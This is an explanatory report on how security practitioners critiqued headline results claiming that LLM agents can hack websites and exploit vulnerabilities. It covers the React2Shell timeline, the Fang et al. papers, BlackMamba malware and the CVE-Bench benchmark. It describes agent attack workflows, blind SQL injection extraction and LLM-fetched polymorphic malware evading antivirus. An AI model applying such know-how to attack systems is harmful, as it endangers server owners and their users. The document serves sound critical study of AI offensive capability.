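# Security practitioners' critiques of headline AI hacking results, 2023 to 2025

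## Background: how software is attacked and who was arguing

Between 2023 and 2025, university researchers, technology companies and a US defence agency announced that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could hack, that is, find weaknesses in software and use them to make it do what its makers never intended. Most of these systems relied on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who attack and defend software for a living responded publicly, often within weeks, and many thought the announcements were overstated. Much of the argument was about what words meant. An academic and a security tester could look at the same result and disagree on whether a system had "exploited" anything, because each used the word for a different step of an attack.

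### The life of one vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend. An exploit is the input, code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of it. At the end of 2025, a flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages, went from report to mass attack in about a week. The people involved recorded the date of almost every step.

Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 29 November through the bug bounty of Meta, the company where React began. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. Until that day the flaw was a zero-day vulnerability in practitioners' usual sense, meaning that the maker did not know of it, so no patch existed. According to React (2025), the team that maintains the library, Meta's researchers confirmed the flaw on 30 November, a fix was ready on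 1 December, and the team released the patch and announced the flaw publicly on 3 December. The team also rated the flaw 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

Four days is fast compared with the 90 days that Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers at Google, gives a software maker to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Willis (2025) explained that if the fix arrives in time, users get another 30 days to install it.

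The announcement carried the identifier CVE-2025-55182, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A published entry needs only an identifier, a prose description and one public reference, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the purpose of an entry is to let separate parties be confident that they mean the same flaw. Schaumann (2025), in *CVE-2025-55182*, passed the news to an open-source security mailing list the same day, with a short description of the type of flaw and the affected versions. The React team held back further technical details until the fix had spread. A reader of such an entry learns what is broken and where, but often gets no instructions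 for attacking it.

From this point the flaw was a one-day (or "N-day") vulnerability, meaning it was public but not yet patched on the system under attack. The patch helps attackers, who can compare the code before and after to work out what was fixed. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) recalled how long this used to take. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

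With React the wait was much shorter. Practitioners look for a proof of concept, a published minimal exploit that shows a vulnerability is real, and one appeared within hours. Datadog Security Labs reported that it did not work and that some of the early ones were visibly AI-generated. In his page on the flaw, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) explained that many of them worked only if a site's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors, which would be unsafe on any version of React. Someone who tried such code on a vulnerable server and saw it fail might conclude that the server was safe.

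A genuine proof of concept appeared about 30 hours after the announcement. The security company Rapid7 had confirmed it by the afternoon of 4 December, US Eastern time, according to its *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Davidson published his own the next day. By then Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, also had a module for the vulnerability, so attackers no longer had to write their own exploit.

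Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, reported in its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* that the first exploitation attempts came within hours of the announcement. Many of the attempts must have failed, because Amazon's cloud division saw many attackers using public proofs of concept that did not work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* (2025). The same article reported more than 77,000 vulnerable internet addresses.

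*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, gives the fullest account of a single victim. On 5 December, a little over nine hours after Rapid7's confirmation, the first intruder installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the server. Over the next two days, other intruders added backdoors, which let them return at will, and the server received suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses. The owner found out on the evening of 7 December, when a user reported that someone had replaced the home page with a warning, in four languages, to install the patch.

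### Four kinds of web flaw

The React flaw allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run any command they chose on someone else's server. React lets a visitor's browser call functions on the server by sending a request, which the server unpacks to see which function to run. Without logging in, an attacker could send a request malformed in a way that made the server run the attacker's code during the unpacking.

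Three other types come up repeatedly in the disputes.

- SQL injection takes its name from the language in which programs query databases. An attacker types database commands into a form or a web address, and a careless site passes them on to its database, which may hand over private records.
- Cross-site scripting places an attacker's script in a web page, where the browsers of other visitors run it. The usual target is a visitor's logged-in session and not the server.
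- Cross-site request forgery, as defined in OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, forces a logged-in user to carry out actions they did not intend. It works, as DIGIT (2025) put it in a news report, because browsers automatically attach login details such as cookies to their requests.

These three flaws, led by cross-site scripting, hold the top three places in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a yearly ranking by the non-profit that operates the CVE catalogue. They are much less prominent in real attacks. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and when MITRE ranked weaknesses by that catalogue, cross-site scripting fell to tenth while SQL injection and cross-site request forgery dropped out of the top ten. One possible reason MITRE offered is that attackers prefer flaws that gain them more, such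 as those that allow code execution. A system's success on these three flaws is therefore better evidence of what it can do against ordinary websites than of whether it could carry out the break-ins that CISA tracks.

### Scanners and agents

Software that attacks software is much older than language models. Scanners, for example, use fixed rules to test for known kinds of vulnerability. Some SQL injections are "blind", meaning that the site never displays what the database returns. A tool can still detect them by sending a command that tells the database to pause. If the page comes back late, the database ran the command. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, recalled automating this technique more than 15 years earlier, when he tested web applications for a living.

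An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a terminal or a browser. The model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next one. No one has to write a rule for each situation in advance. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent in 91 lines of code around GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They gave it a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a way to run programs. One successful attack on a plugin for WordPress, the website software, took 100 steps, 70 of them to navigate the site.

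Agents behave differently from run to run, so researchers run them several times on each task. Many of the disputed papers report pass at 5, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 vulnerabilities, and it scored 87 percent by this measure, or 13 of the 15, but only 40 percent of its individual runs succeeded. The two figures are compatible because an agent with a 40 percent chance on each of five independent tries has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once. The real score was a little lower because GPT-4 failed every attempt on two of the vulnerabilities. The group had argued in an earlier paper, which Rohlf quoted, that an attack needs to succeed only once. That is a fair reason to report pass at 5, but 87 percent is about twice the agent's success rate on a single try.

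### From a flaw to stolen data

"Hacking" can refer to at least four separate jobs: finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, getting into a network whose owners patch their machines and watch for intruders, and copying data out before the owners notice.

Success at one of these steps is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 vulnerabilities when Fang and colleagues gave it the CVE description, but only one when they withheld the description and it had to find each flaw itself. Without the description, it identified the right vulnerability in five cases but failed to exploit four of them.

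Much stronger models show a similar drop between a proof of concept and a finished exploit. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's Claude Mythos Preview model 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. The model produced a proof of concept that crashed the unpatched software for 14 of them, and for eight it went on to write an exploit that could read a secret file ordinary web code can't reach. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test used only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, not the whole browser. The researchers added that attackers in a real campaign would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

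The Japanese server illustrates the later stages. The intruders had working exploits and were running their own code on the machine. One of them had set up a hidden remote connection on a port that computers normally use to look up web addresses. JPCERT/CC still could not tell what the attackers wanted, and it did not mention any stolen data in its account.

CISA also distinguishes between some of these stages. It judges whether a vulnerability is "exploitable" by how easily an attacker could use it, and calls it "exploited" only when there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts in the wild count as exploitation, but scanning, security research and the existence of a proof of concept do not. By this standard, a laboratory test is evidence only about exploitability.

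### The critics and what they accept as proof

The critics came from several lines of work. Vulnerability researchers look for flaws that no one has reported, as Davidson did. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to show where the defences are weak. Incident responders investigate real intrusions to reconstruct what happened. This report calls all of them practitioners.

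The critics mostly published outside academic journals. Chris Rohlf, a former penetration tester, criticised the first website-hacking paper on his personal site in February 2024. Two months later he added *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024), in which he disagreed with the conclusions of a paper by Fang and colleagues. The next day Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended it to Dailydave, a mailing list for security specialists. Koshy compared the state of AI to the age of the Hindenburg, the airship that burned in 1937, but the thread also included the worry that people installing patches were losing a race against exploits. The trade press covered the subject under headlines such as ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, and some of the objections of 2025 appeared on Mastodon, a decentralised social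 network.

Rohlf's quick response in February was based on a close reading of the paper. He did not repeat the experiment, and could not have, because the researchers had released neither their prompts nor their test sites. He was also arguing for his own view that AI would favour defenders, and he objected to what he called the "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity and must be controlled.

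Practitioners accept different proof for different claims. For a vulnerability, they accept a proof of concept that other people can run and that works on the vulnerable version for the reason given. Reports without one can easily be wrong. Davidson warned that people were sending React reports to bug bounties based on scanner results alone, and that many might be false positives because some hosting companies had already blocked the attack. A false positive is a report of a vulnerability that does not exist or that no one can exploit. For an intrusion, investigators publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check their own systems. JPCERT/CC gave a timeline to the minute, the addresses of two attacker-controlled servers and the digital fingerprints of 11 files. For a new attack tool, Rohlf wanted a comparison with existing tools, the prompts and a description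 of the sites under test.

Practitioners withhold details of attacks, at least for a while. Davidson gave people time to patch by withholding his proof of concept until someone else's was public. Fang and colleagues left their prompt out of the paper, citing ethics, but offered it on request. Rohlf found such caution strange in the group's earlier study because the attacks in it were not new.

### The disputed claims in order

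- February 2024: researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign report that language model agents can autonomously hack websites.
- April 2024: the same group reports that a GPT-4 agent exploited 87 percent of a set of 15 one-day vulnerabilities.
- June 2024: a paper from the group, whose abstract Schneier, in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, reprinted, claims that teams of agents can exploit zero-day vulnerabilities.
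- June 2025: the start-up XBOW announces that its AI penetration tester ranks first on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a bug bounty platform.
- August 2025: the US defence research agency DARPA announces that finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge found and patched flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.
- November 2025: Anthropic reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign.

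## Doing more than existing tools could already do

Scanners already automate many attacks, so an AI system that can carry one out does not necessarily give attackers anything extra. The useful comparison is with what the same attacker could do without AI. An AI system adds offensive capability if it succeeds where existing tools fail, or if it does the same job for less money or requires less skill from the attacker. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) draws a similar distinction between capability uplift, where AI makes up for skill that attackers lack, and throughput uplift, where it lets them work faster and at larger scale.

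### BlackMamba and self-changing malware

The comparison with existing tools was already in dispute in March 2023, when the security company HYAS released BlackMamba, a demonstration of malware that used a language model to write part of its code. BlackMamba was a keylogger, a program that records what a victim types, but the file delivered to the victim's machine contained no keylogging code. When the file ran, it requested that code from OpenAI's model and executed it in memory, without saving it to disk. The code was different each time. Malware that changes in this way, called polymorphic malware, can get past antivirus products that look for copies of known malicious files. HYAS (2023) also stressed that attackers didn't need their own server to deliver the malicious code.

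The trade publication Dark Reading reported the claim the next day in *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023). Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches the programs running on a computer for suspicious behaviour. SentinelOne, which sells such software, replied in *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* that all the techniques involved were old. Attackers had long hidden their traffic among visits to legitimate services such as Dropbox, polymorphic malware had already helped push the industry beyond traditional antivirus, and keeping malicious code in memory was a familiar way to avoid checks on the disk.

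SentinelOne supported this claim with a video of its product catching a "BlackMamba-style" program, but the video did not test the feature HYAS had advertised, which was fetching malicious code while the program ran. According to SentinelOne (2023), its staff manually asked ChatGPT for keylogging code, pasted the result into a script and converted the script into an ordinary program. The finished program therefore already contained its malicious code.

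Later data fits SentinelOne's argument that security software detects malware by what it does, regardless of who wrote it. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. None required a new detection method, and only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, in records that ended in June 2025. Those records cannot show attacks that the vendor's products missed.

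Unit 42 also found seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware built within six days, and took the pace as a sign that its developer had used a language model. If so, AI saved the developer time even though the result was conventional. It is less clear from the early demonstrations whether AI also reduced the skill required. CyberArk, another security company, used ChatGPT to build polymorphic malware, and ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* reported that CyberArk's experts needed weeks.

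### The February 2024 website paper

The first of the disputed academic papers was easier to judge against existing tools because it dealt with common website flaws that such tools already cover. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) set up websites with 15 vulnerabilities, isolated from real users. Their agent could use a browser and a terminal and run Python code. It also had six public documents about web attacks and a detailed prompt that encouraged it to be creative, try different strategies and pursue the promising ones, but did not tell it which vulnerability to look for. For each vulnerability, the agent had ten minutes to reach a set goal, such as stealing private user data.

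Using GPT-4, the agent reached the goal at least once in five attempts on 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities (73.3 percent), and in 42.7 percent of individual runs. With GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it succeeded only at one simple SQL injection, and with eight open-source models it never succeeded.

GPT-4's results fell steeply with difficulty, as the researchers had rated it beforehand:

| Difficulty | Vulnerabilities | Solved at least once in five attempts | Successful runs |
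|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 4 | 17 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 13 of 30 |
| Hard | 5 | 2 | 2 of 25 |

The agent also depended on the researchers' preparation. When they removed both the documents and the detailed prompt, its score at five attempts dropped to 13 percent. Removing either one alone stopped it from solving any of the hard vulnerabilities.

Fang and colleagues then tried about 50 real websites, leaving out those unlikely to be vulnerable and favouring older ones that looked neglected. GPT-4 found one cross-site scripting flaw. The affected site kept no personal information, so the researchers saw no concrete harm from the flaw. They could not find the site's creator to report it.

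The researchers estimated a cost of $9.81 per successful attack, based on an average of about $4.19 per run and a 42.7 percent success rate. They estimated that a human analyst would cost about $80, assuming five attempts of 20 minutes each at $50 an hour. The $9.81 figure applies to sites they knew were vulnerable. At the same price per run, one pass over the 50 live sites would have cost about $210 and yielded the single scripting flaw.

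### How sqlmap reads a database it cannot see

Fang and colleagues compared the agent's cost with that of a person but not with that of an existing tool. This was Rohlf's main objection in his critique of 19 February 2024. He named two programs that they had not mentioned: sqlmap, a free tool for SQL injection, and Burp, a toolkit for testing websites. Rohlf argued that without a comparison, it was hard to judge whether the agent gave an attacker any advantage.

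Blind SQL injection, which seems to call for intelligence, shows why the omission matters. It lets attackers read a database even though the site never displays the query results. As OWASP's *Blind SQL Injection* explains, they ask the database true-or-false questions and infer the answers from how the site responds. *Blind SQL injection*, a tutorial from PortSwigger, the company behind Burp, uses the example of a site that shows "Welcome back" when a query finds a match. The attacker adds a condition to the query, for instance that the first character of the administrator's password comes after "m" in the alphabet. If the greeting appears, the condition is true.

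A program can extract hidden text from a site's database without understanding the site. sqlmap's *Techniques* describes how the tool recovers the text one character at a time by bisection, halving the range of possible characters with each question. The standard ASCII set has 128 (2⁷) characters, so seven questions can identify any one of them. A 20-character password therefore takes at most 140 requests. The same procedure recovers the names of tables and columns, which the attacker can use to locate the passwords. If the page looks the same whatever the answer, sqlmap can use the database's response time instead.

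Hotchkies presented *Blind SQL Injection Automation Techniques* at the Black Hat security conference in 2004, 20 years before the website paper. Damele's *sqlmap user's manual* (2009) described an automatic tool that could list a database's users. Starting the tool takes little skill. In an example from Kali Linux, a collection of security tools, the user types one line that contains a web address and asks for the names of the databases behind it.

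Fang and colleagues singled out a "hard SQL union" attack, which they described as blind, as evidence of what their agent could do. GPT-4 succeeded at it in one run out of five. A union attack adds the results of a second query to those of the first, so it normally works only if the site displays query results somewhere. According to PortSwigger's tutorial, it does not work on truly blind flaws. In their own list of vulnerabilities, the researchers wrote only that the server returned no error messages, so the task was probably easier than the word "blind" suggests.

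### Rohlf's other objections

Rohlf pointed out that trial and error works unusually well against websites. A failed attack may crash an ordinary program, but a web server usually responds to a request it cannot handle with an error code and keeps running. Busy sites also receive so many junk requests that a few hundred more hardly stand out. He therefore saw little sign of special ability in an agent that tried one attack after another. For several of the flaws, he thought the agent's number of "function calls" was similar to the number of requests a conventional tool would need, or a little lower. This comparison was shaky because he presumed that a function call meant one web request. Fang and colleagues used the term for one use of a tool, and a single use could run a Python script that sends hundreds of requests.

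Rohlf also objected that readers knew almost nothing about the test sites, including their complexity and programming language. One step in a successful attack was to "read the source code" and find how the site built its database query. Visitors to an ordinary website cannot see that code. Rohlf accepted that many web frameworks are open source, but the code a business writes on top of them usually is not. Two months later, Fang and colleagues themselves called the February targets "toy websites", which supports his objection.

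Rohlf's complaint about the goal was less convincing. He found the instruction to "hack the website" imprecise, since different flaws have different targets. However, the researchers had defined success separately for each vulnerability, and a vague instruction makes the agent's task harder. They did not list the goals, though, so readers cannot tell how much damage each success represented.

Rohlf noted that the researchers had picked live sites likely to be vulnerable and still found only one flaw. His point is fair, and that result is the paper's best evidence of how the agent would perform outside the laboratory. He went too far in adding that the flaw was not exploitable, because Fang and colleagues had said only that the site held no personal information.

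Rohlf also called the success rates low for a model that probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train. But an attacker doesn't pay for training, so the relevant cost is about $4 per run. Rohlf believed that existing tools did as well or better for much less, but he gave no measurements either. His critique shows that Fang and colleagues had not established an advantage over existing tools, though there may have been one.

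### What AI can do and what only AI can do

Rohlf's demand for a comparison implies a distinction between what AI can do and what only AI can do. Few of GPT-4's 11 successful exploits look like things only AI can do. Three were SQL injections of kinds that sqlmap handles. Rohlf thought conventional tools could manage another three by trial and error: basic cross-site scripting, opening files on the server, and planting code in the templates from which a server builds its pages. Guessing passwords needs only a good password list. A simple cross-site request forgery flaw can be visible in the page itself if a form lacks the secret token that should protect it.

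These eight account for 28 of GPT-4's 32 successful runs. The remaining three attacks were uploading a program disguised as an image, getting past a site's filters to reach an administrator's address, and using a script to send the contents of an administrator's page to the attacker. GPT-4 succeeded in four of its 15 runs on these three. The count of eight relies on Rohlf's professional judgement, since nobody ran the conventional tools on the same sites.

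Taken literally, though, the distinction is too strict. sqlmap would also fail it, because a patient expert could ask the same true-or-false questions by hand. The tool still mattered because it turned hours of skilled work into one command. A fair test has to count savings in money and skill as well as new kinds of attack.

Some later systems pass even the strict version. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the exploit specialist Heelan (2026) had agents write exploits for a vulnerability in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. The flaw was unknown until another of his agents found it, so no scanner could have had a rule for it. But Heelan is an expert who chose the target and built the set-up, so his results are weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same models.

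### Would a general agent lower the skill needed?

The best reply to Rohlf is that agents might help beginners more than existing tools do. Someone using sqlmap still has to know that the tool exists, suspect an SQL injection and find the right web address, and has to learn other tools for other flaws. An agent that can try all the relevant attacks might let its user do without most of that knowledge, even if it were no better than the specialist tool at any single attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the related point that agents can adapt to systems they have not seen before.

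Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) compares AI with the ready-made programs used by "script kiddies", attackers who understand little about computers. As those programs spread, the number of potential attackers grew, and Schneier expects AI to increase it much further. The comparison also supports Rohlf's view, because software was separating ability from skill decades before language models. It remains unclear how much an agent adds to the tools beginners already have.

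Fang and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with beginners, so their experiment could not show how much it would help one. The researchers also supplied some of the expertise a beginner would lack when they chose the documents and wrote the prompt. Without that help, GPT-4 scored 13 percent, which is probably closer to what a beginner would have got from it in early 2024.

A direct test would randomly assign beginners to two groups and give both the same set of unfamiliar websites. Both groups would have the internet, sqlmap, Burp and other standard tools, and one would also have an agent. The researchers would compare how many sites each group broke into, how long it took and what it cost. Some sites should have no known flaws, to show how often people report vulnerabilities that do not exist. A third group of experienced testers with conventional tools would show how close the agent brought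 beginners to professional results.

Biologists have already run a trial of this type. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use the internet with or without leading language models.

The closest equivalent for hacking comes from the research organisation RAND. Its researchers first gave people "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and let them use the leading chatbots of August 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbots did not improve results by a statistically significant amount. Participants had eight hours but almost never solved the harder challenges,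 and even those with some security background struggled.

The researchers then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. They gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20.

This supports the claim about skill much better than anything available in 2024. It suggests that the change came with agents that carry out the work themselves, since chatbot advice had not been enough. But the researchers operated the agent themselves in the second round, so they did not measure how real beginners would do with it, and the targets had no active defenders.

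## Writing an exploit or finding a published one

In April 2024, two months after the website paper, Fang and colleagues moved from home-made test sites to flaws in real software. They reported that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 87 percent of 15 one-day vulnerabilities. This time they also tested existing tools, which exploited none. On 21 April, Rohlf replied that exploits for most of the flaws were already on the web and that the agent could search the web. If he was right, the result is much less impressive than it seems, because writing an exploit from a short public description takes a specialist's skill, while running a published one often takes very little.

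### Fifteen flaws in real software

The researchers took 14 flaws from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. They chose only open-source software because they had to install the vulnerable versions themselves. They also dropped any flaw they could not reproduce, in some cases because the catalogue entry was too vague. This selection probably favoured flaws with good public instructions, which are also the most likely to have a public exploit.

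Most of the 15 flaws were in web software. Five were cross-site scripting, two were cross-site request forgery and one was an SQL injection in a WordPress plugin. The rest included a key leak in a ticket reservation system and a flaw in runc, which runs software in isolated containers, that let an attacker break out of the container. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity.

ACIDRain, the flaw from the academic paper, best shows the work involved. A shop's website may check that a voucher is unused and only mark it as used a moment later. An attacker who sends many orders at the same instant can get several of them past the check before the site updates its records. Attackers once used a form of ACIDRain to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The agent attacked a test shop this way by collecting the links on the site, placing a trial order to learn which fields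 the checkout page needed, writing a Python program to exploit the timing gap, and running it.

GPT-4 never succeeded on two of the flaws. One was in Iris, a platform for investigating security incidents, whose menus depend on JavaScript. The agent kept trying to use forms and buttons that it had not yet opened. The other was in Hertzbeat. The detailed description of that flaw was in Chinese, and the researchers suspected that this had confused the agent, whose instructions were in English.

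### How much 13 out of 15 can show

The headline percentage comes from 13 successes on only 15 flaws, so its 95 percent confidence interval, by the exact binomial method, runs from about 60 to 98 percent. That interval accounts only for chance and assumes that the flaws were independent and drawn at random. The researchers picked them, and two of the WordPress flaws share a CVE number.

The success rate of 40 percent per run also doesn't show how evenly GPT-4's successes were spread across the flaws. Five runs on each of 15 flaws make 75 runs, of which 30 succeeded. None of the successes was on Iris or Hertzbeat, so the other 13 flaws averaged 2.3 successes in five runs. If GPT-4 had the same chance on each of the 13, about 46 percent per run, it would solve any one of them within five tries about 95 percent of the time, and a nearly perfect score at five attempts would be unsurprising. But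 the same totals could come from four flaws that GPT-4 exploited every time and nine that it exploited about once in five runs. An agent with equal chances on all 13 would be much more useful to an attacker. Fang and colleagues did not publish the number of successes for each flaw, so readers cannot tell which kind of agent they had built.

### Rohlf's list of public exploits

Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. He argued that, since the agent had a web search tool, the simplest explanation for its success was that it had looked the exploits up.

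Fang and colleagues had guarded against a related problem, which is that a model can remember exploits from its training data. They pointed out that 11 of the flaws (not the same 11 as Rohlf's) became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023. GPT-4 exploited nine of these, including one in a Python package, which the researchers took as evidence that it could write working attack code for a flaw absent from its training data. This doesn't rule out that GPT-4 found published exploits by searching for them. Even the newest flaw in the set dates from 18 March 2024, weeks before the paper came out, and in the React case a working exploit appeared about 30 hours after the announcement.

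By Rohlf's own figures, however, retrieval cannot explain every success. He found no public exploit for four of the 15 flaws, and GPT-4 failed on only two, so it must have succeeded on at least two for which he knew of no exploit. One of these was in Peering Manager, a program for network operators. That success is modest evidence that GPT-4 can write exploits, but the flaw let an attacker plant code in the server's page templates, and Rohlf had said in February that conventional tools could already carry out this kind of attack.

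The other models' failures also complicate his explanation. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models the same test, and none exploited a single flaw. If a ready-made exploit and a search engine were enough, at least one of the nine should have succeeded. The researchers had the impression that these models were much worse at using tools, so they may have failed before a search could help them. In early 2024, then, every model in the test except GPT-4 seems to have been unable even to find a published exploit, adapt it to a target and run it.

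The researchers' cost figures show that in an average run GPT-4 read 347,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) but wrote only 1,700. Over 24 steps, that comes to about 70 tokens per step, enough for a command or a few lines of code. GPT-4 was therefore either writing short attacks or running code it had downloaded, rather than composing long programs. Both are possible, since many web attacks fit on one line. Most of the agent's 100-step attack on WordPress was navigation, and a published exploit would have spared it little of that work.

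A log of the agent's searches would show, for each flaw, whether it wrote an exploit or found a published one, but Fang and colleagues published no logs, and they withheld their prompt at OpenAI's request. They also didn't run the most useful control, which would have been to keep the CVE description and remove web search. Instead they removed the description, and the score fell from 13 flaws to one. That drop fits Rohlf's explanation, because the description contains useful search terms. But the score would also have fallen if GPT-4 had been writing its own exploits and needed the description to know what to attack.

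Finding published exploits is a plausible explanation for many of GPT-4's successes, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular one, and it does not explain the whole result. Part of the disagreement is also about the word "exploit". An attacker who breaks into a server with a downloaded exploit has still exploited the server, so in that sense the paper's title is accurate wherever GPT-4 got its code. The source of the code matters for the broader suggestion by Fang and colleagues that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", an ability that smaller models lack entirely, though they added that this needed more investigation.

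Whether an agent wrote an exploit or found a published one matters less to the owner of an unpatched server. Many of the early React exploits did not work, so an agent that could pick out a good one and adapt it would save an attacker real effort. Rohlf's objection is also limited to the evidence from 2024. Heelan's agents later wrote exploits for a QuickJS flaw that had never been public, so they had nothing to copy.

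### Identifying a flaw without the description

Without the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 succeeded once, a rate of 7 percent with a confidence interval from below 1 to about 32 percent. Taggart, another practitioner who criticised the paper, objected to a different figure, the 33.3 percent of flaws that GPT-4 correctly identified at least once in five attempts.

The figure is hard to interpret because the researchers did not define what counted as identifying a vulnerability or report how many wrong answers GPT-4 gave along the way. They observed that the agent typically settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider others. Five of the 15 flaws were cross-site scripting, so an agent that guessed "cross-site scripting" every time would name the right type in a third of cases. There is no sign that GPT-4 did this, but such guesses might have counted as identifying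 the flaw. For a penetration tester, identifying a flaw means naming the page, the field and the input that triggers it.

Fang and colleagues also wrote that GPT-4 found 55.6 percent of the flaws published after its training data ended, which appears to be a mistake. There were 11 of those flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6 percent. Five out of nine does, and GPT-4 had exploited nine of the later flaws when given the description, so the researchers may have divided by the wrong total. Five out of 11 would be 45 percent.

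### What ZAP and Metasploit are for

The April paper compared the agent with two existing tools, ZAP and Metasploit, and both scored zero. ZAP is a free scanner that explores a website and sends standard probes to the pages and forms it finds. Metasploit is a toolkit of ready-made exploits, so it is useful against a particular flaw mainly when someone has already written a module for it.

GPT-4's score rose from one flaw to 13 when it was given the CVE descriptions, which neither tool can read. Because the tools know nothing about the target, the fair comparison is with GPT-4 when it also knows nothing about it. In that comparison, GPT-4 exploited one flaw and the tools exploited none.

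The scanners' 0 percent score was also partly due to the test's design. Fang and colleagues could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, including those in Python packages, but still reported 0 percent for the whole set. They added that such scanners cannot exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, which would mean the scanners had no chance in a test of exploitation. They did not try sqlmap, although one of the flaws was an SQL injection, and they mentioned Burp as a common tool but did not test it.

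Someone attacking a newly published flaw without AI would normally look for a public exploit and run it. By Rohlf's count, this approach could have exploited up to 11 of the 15 flaws if all the public exploits worked, compared with 13 for GPT-4. Fang and colleagues should have measured this baseline but did not.

### The sum behind $8.80

Fang and colleagues estimated that one exploit cost $8.80 with the agent and $25 with a human expert. The agent's figure is the average cost of a run, $3.52, divided by the success rate of 40 percent. Almost all of the $3.52 paid for the text that GPT-4 read. For the expert, the researchers assumed half an hour of work at $50 an hour, without timing anyone. They described the numbers as estimates meant only to show trends.

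The $8.80 figure gives repeated successes on the same flaw the same weight as the first. All 75 runs cost about $264 and produced exploits for 13 flaws, or about $20 per flaw. An attacker who stopped after the first success on each flaw would pay less. Without the CVE descriptions, a similar number of runs would have cost more than $200 and produced an exploit for one flaw.

The half-hour estimate for an expert is the weakest part of the calculation. If an expert needs only 30 minutes, the exploits were probably simple or already available, as Rohlf believed. But if the expert has to write them from a description, 30 minutes is probably far too short, and the agent saved much more than the researchers claimed.

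A later project from the same laboratory suggests how long the work can take. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that installing a vulnerable application and reproducing an exploit for it typically took five to 24 person-hours, or $250 to $1,200 per flaw at $50 an hour. The range is only a rough guide, because these were different flaws and much of the time may have gone on installation.

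### CVE-Bench and the problem of choosing the flaws

CVE-Bench, released in March 2025, is a set of 40 web application flaws for testing agents. Zhu and colleagues considered every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept those that were rated critical, affected free and open-source web applications, did not depend on one operating system, and could be reproduced. Choosing the flaws by rule made it harder to favour easy ones by accident.

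They also replaced human judgement of success with automatic checks. An agent wins if it reaches any one of eight goals:

- making the site stop responding
- reading secret files on the server
- creating a file on the server
- reading a secret database table
- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- giving an ordinary user more privileges
- making the server send a request to a forbidden address

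For each task, the researchers built a reference exploit to prove the flaw was real. They started from a published proof of concept if there was one, and otherwise worked from the description and the patch.

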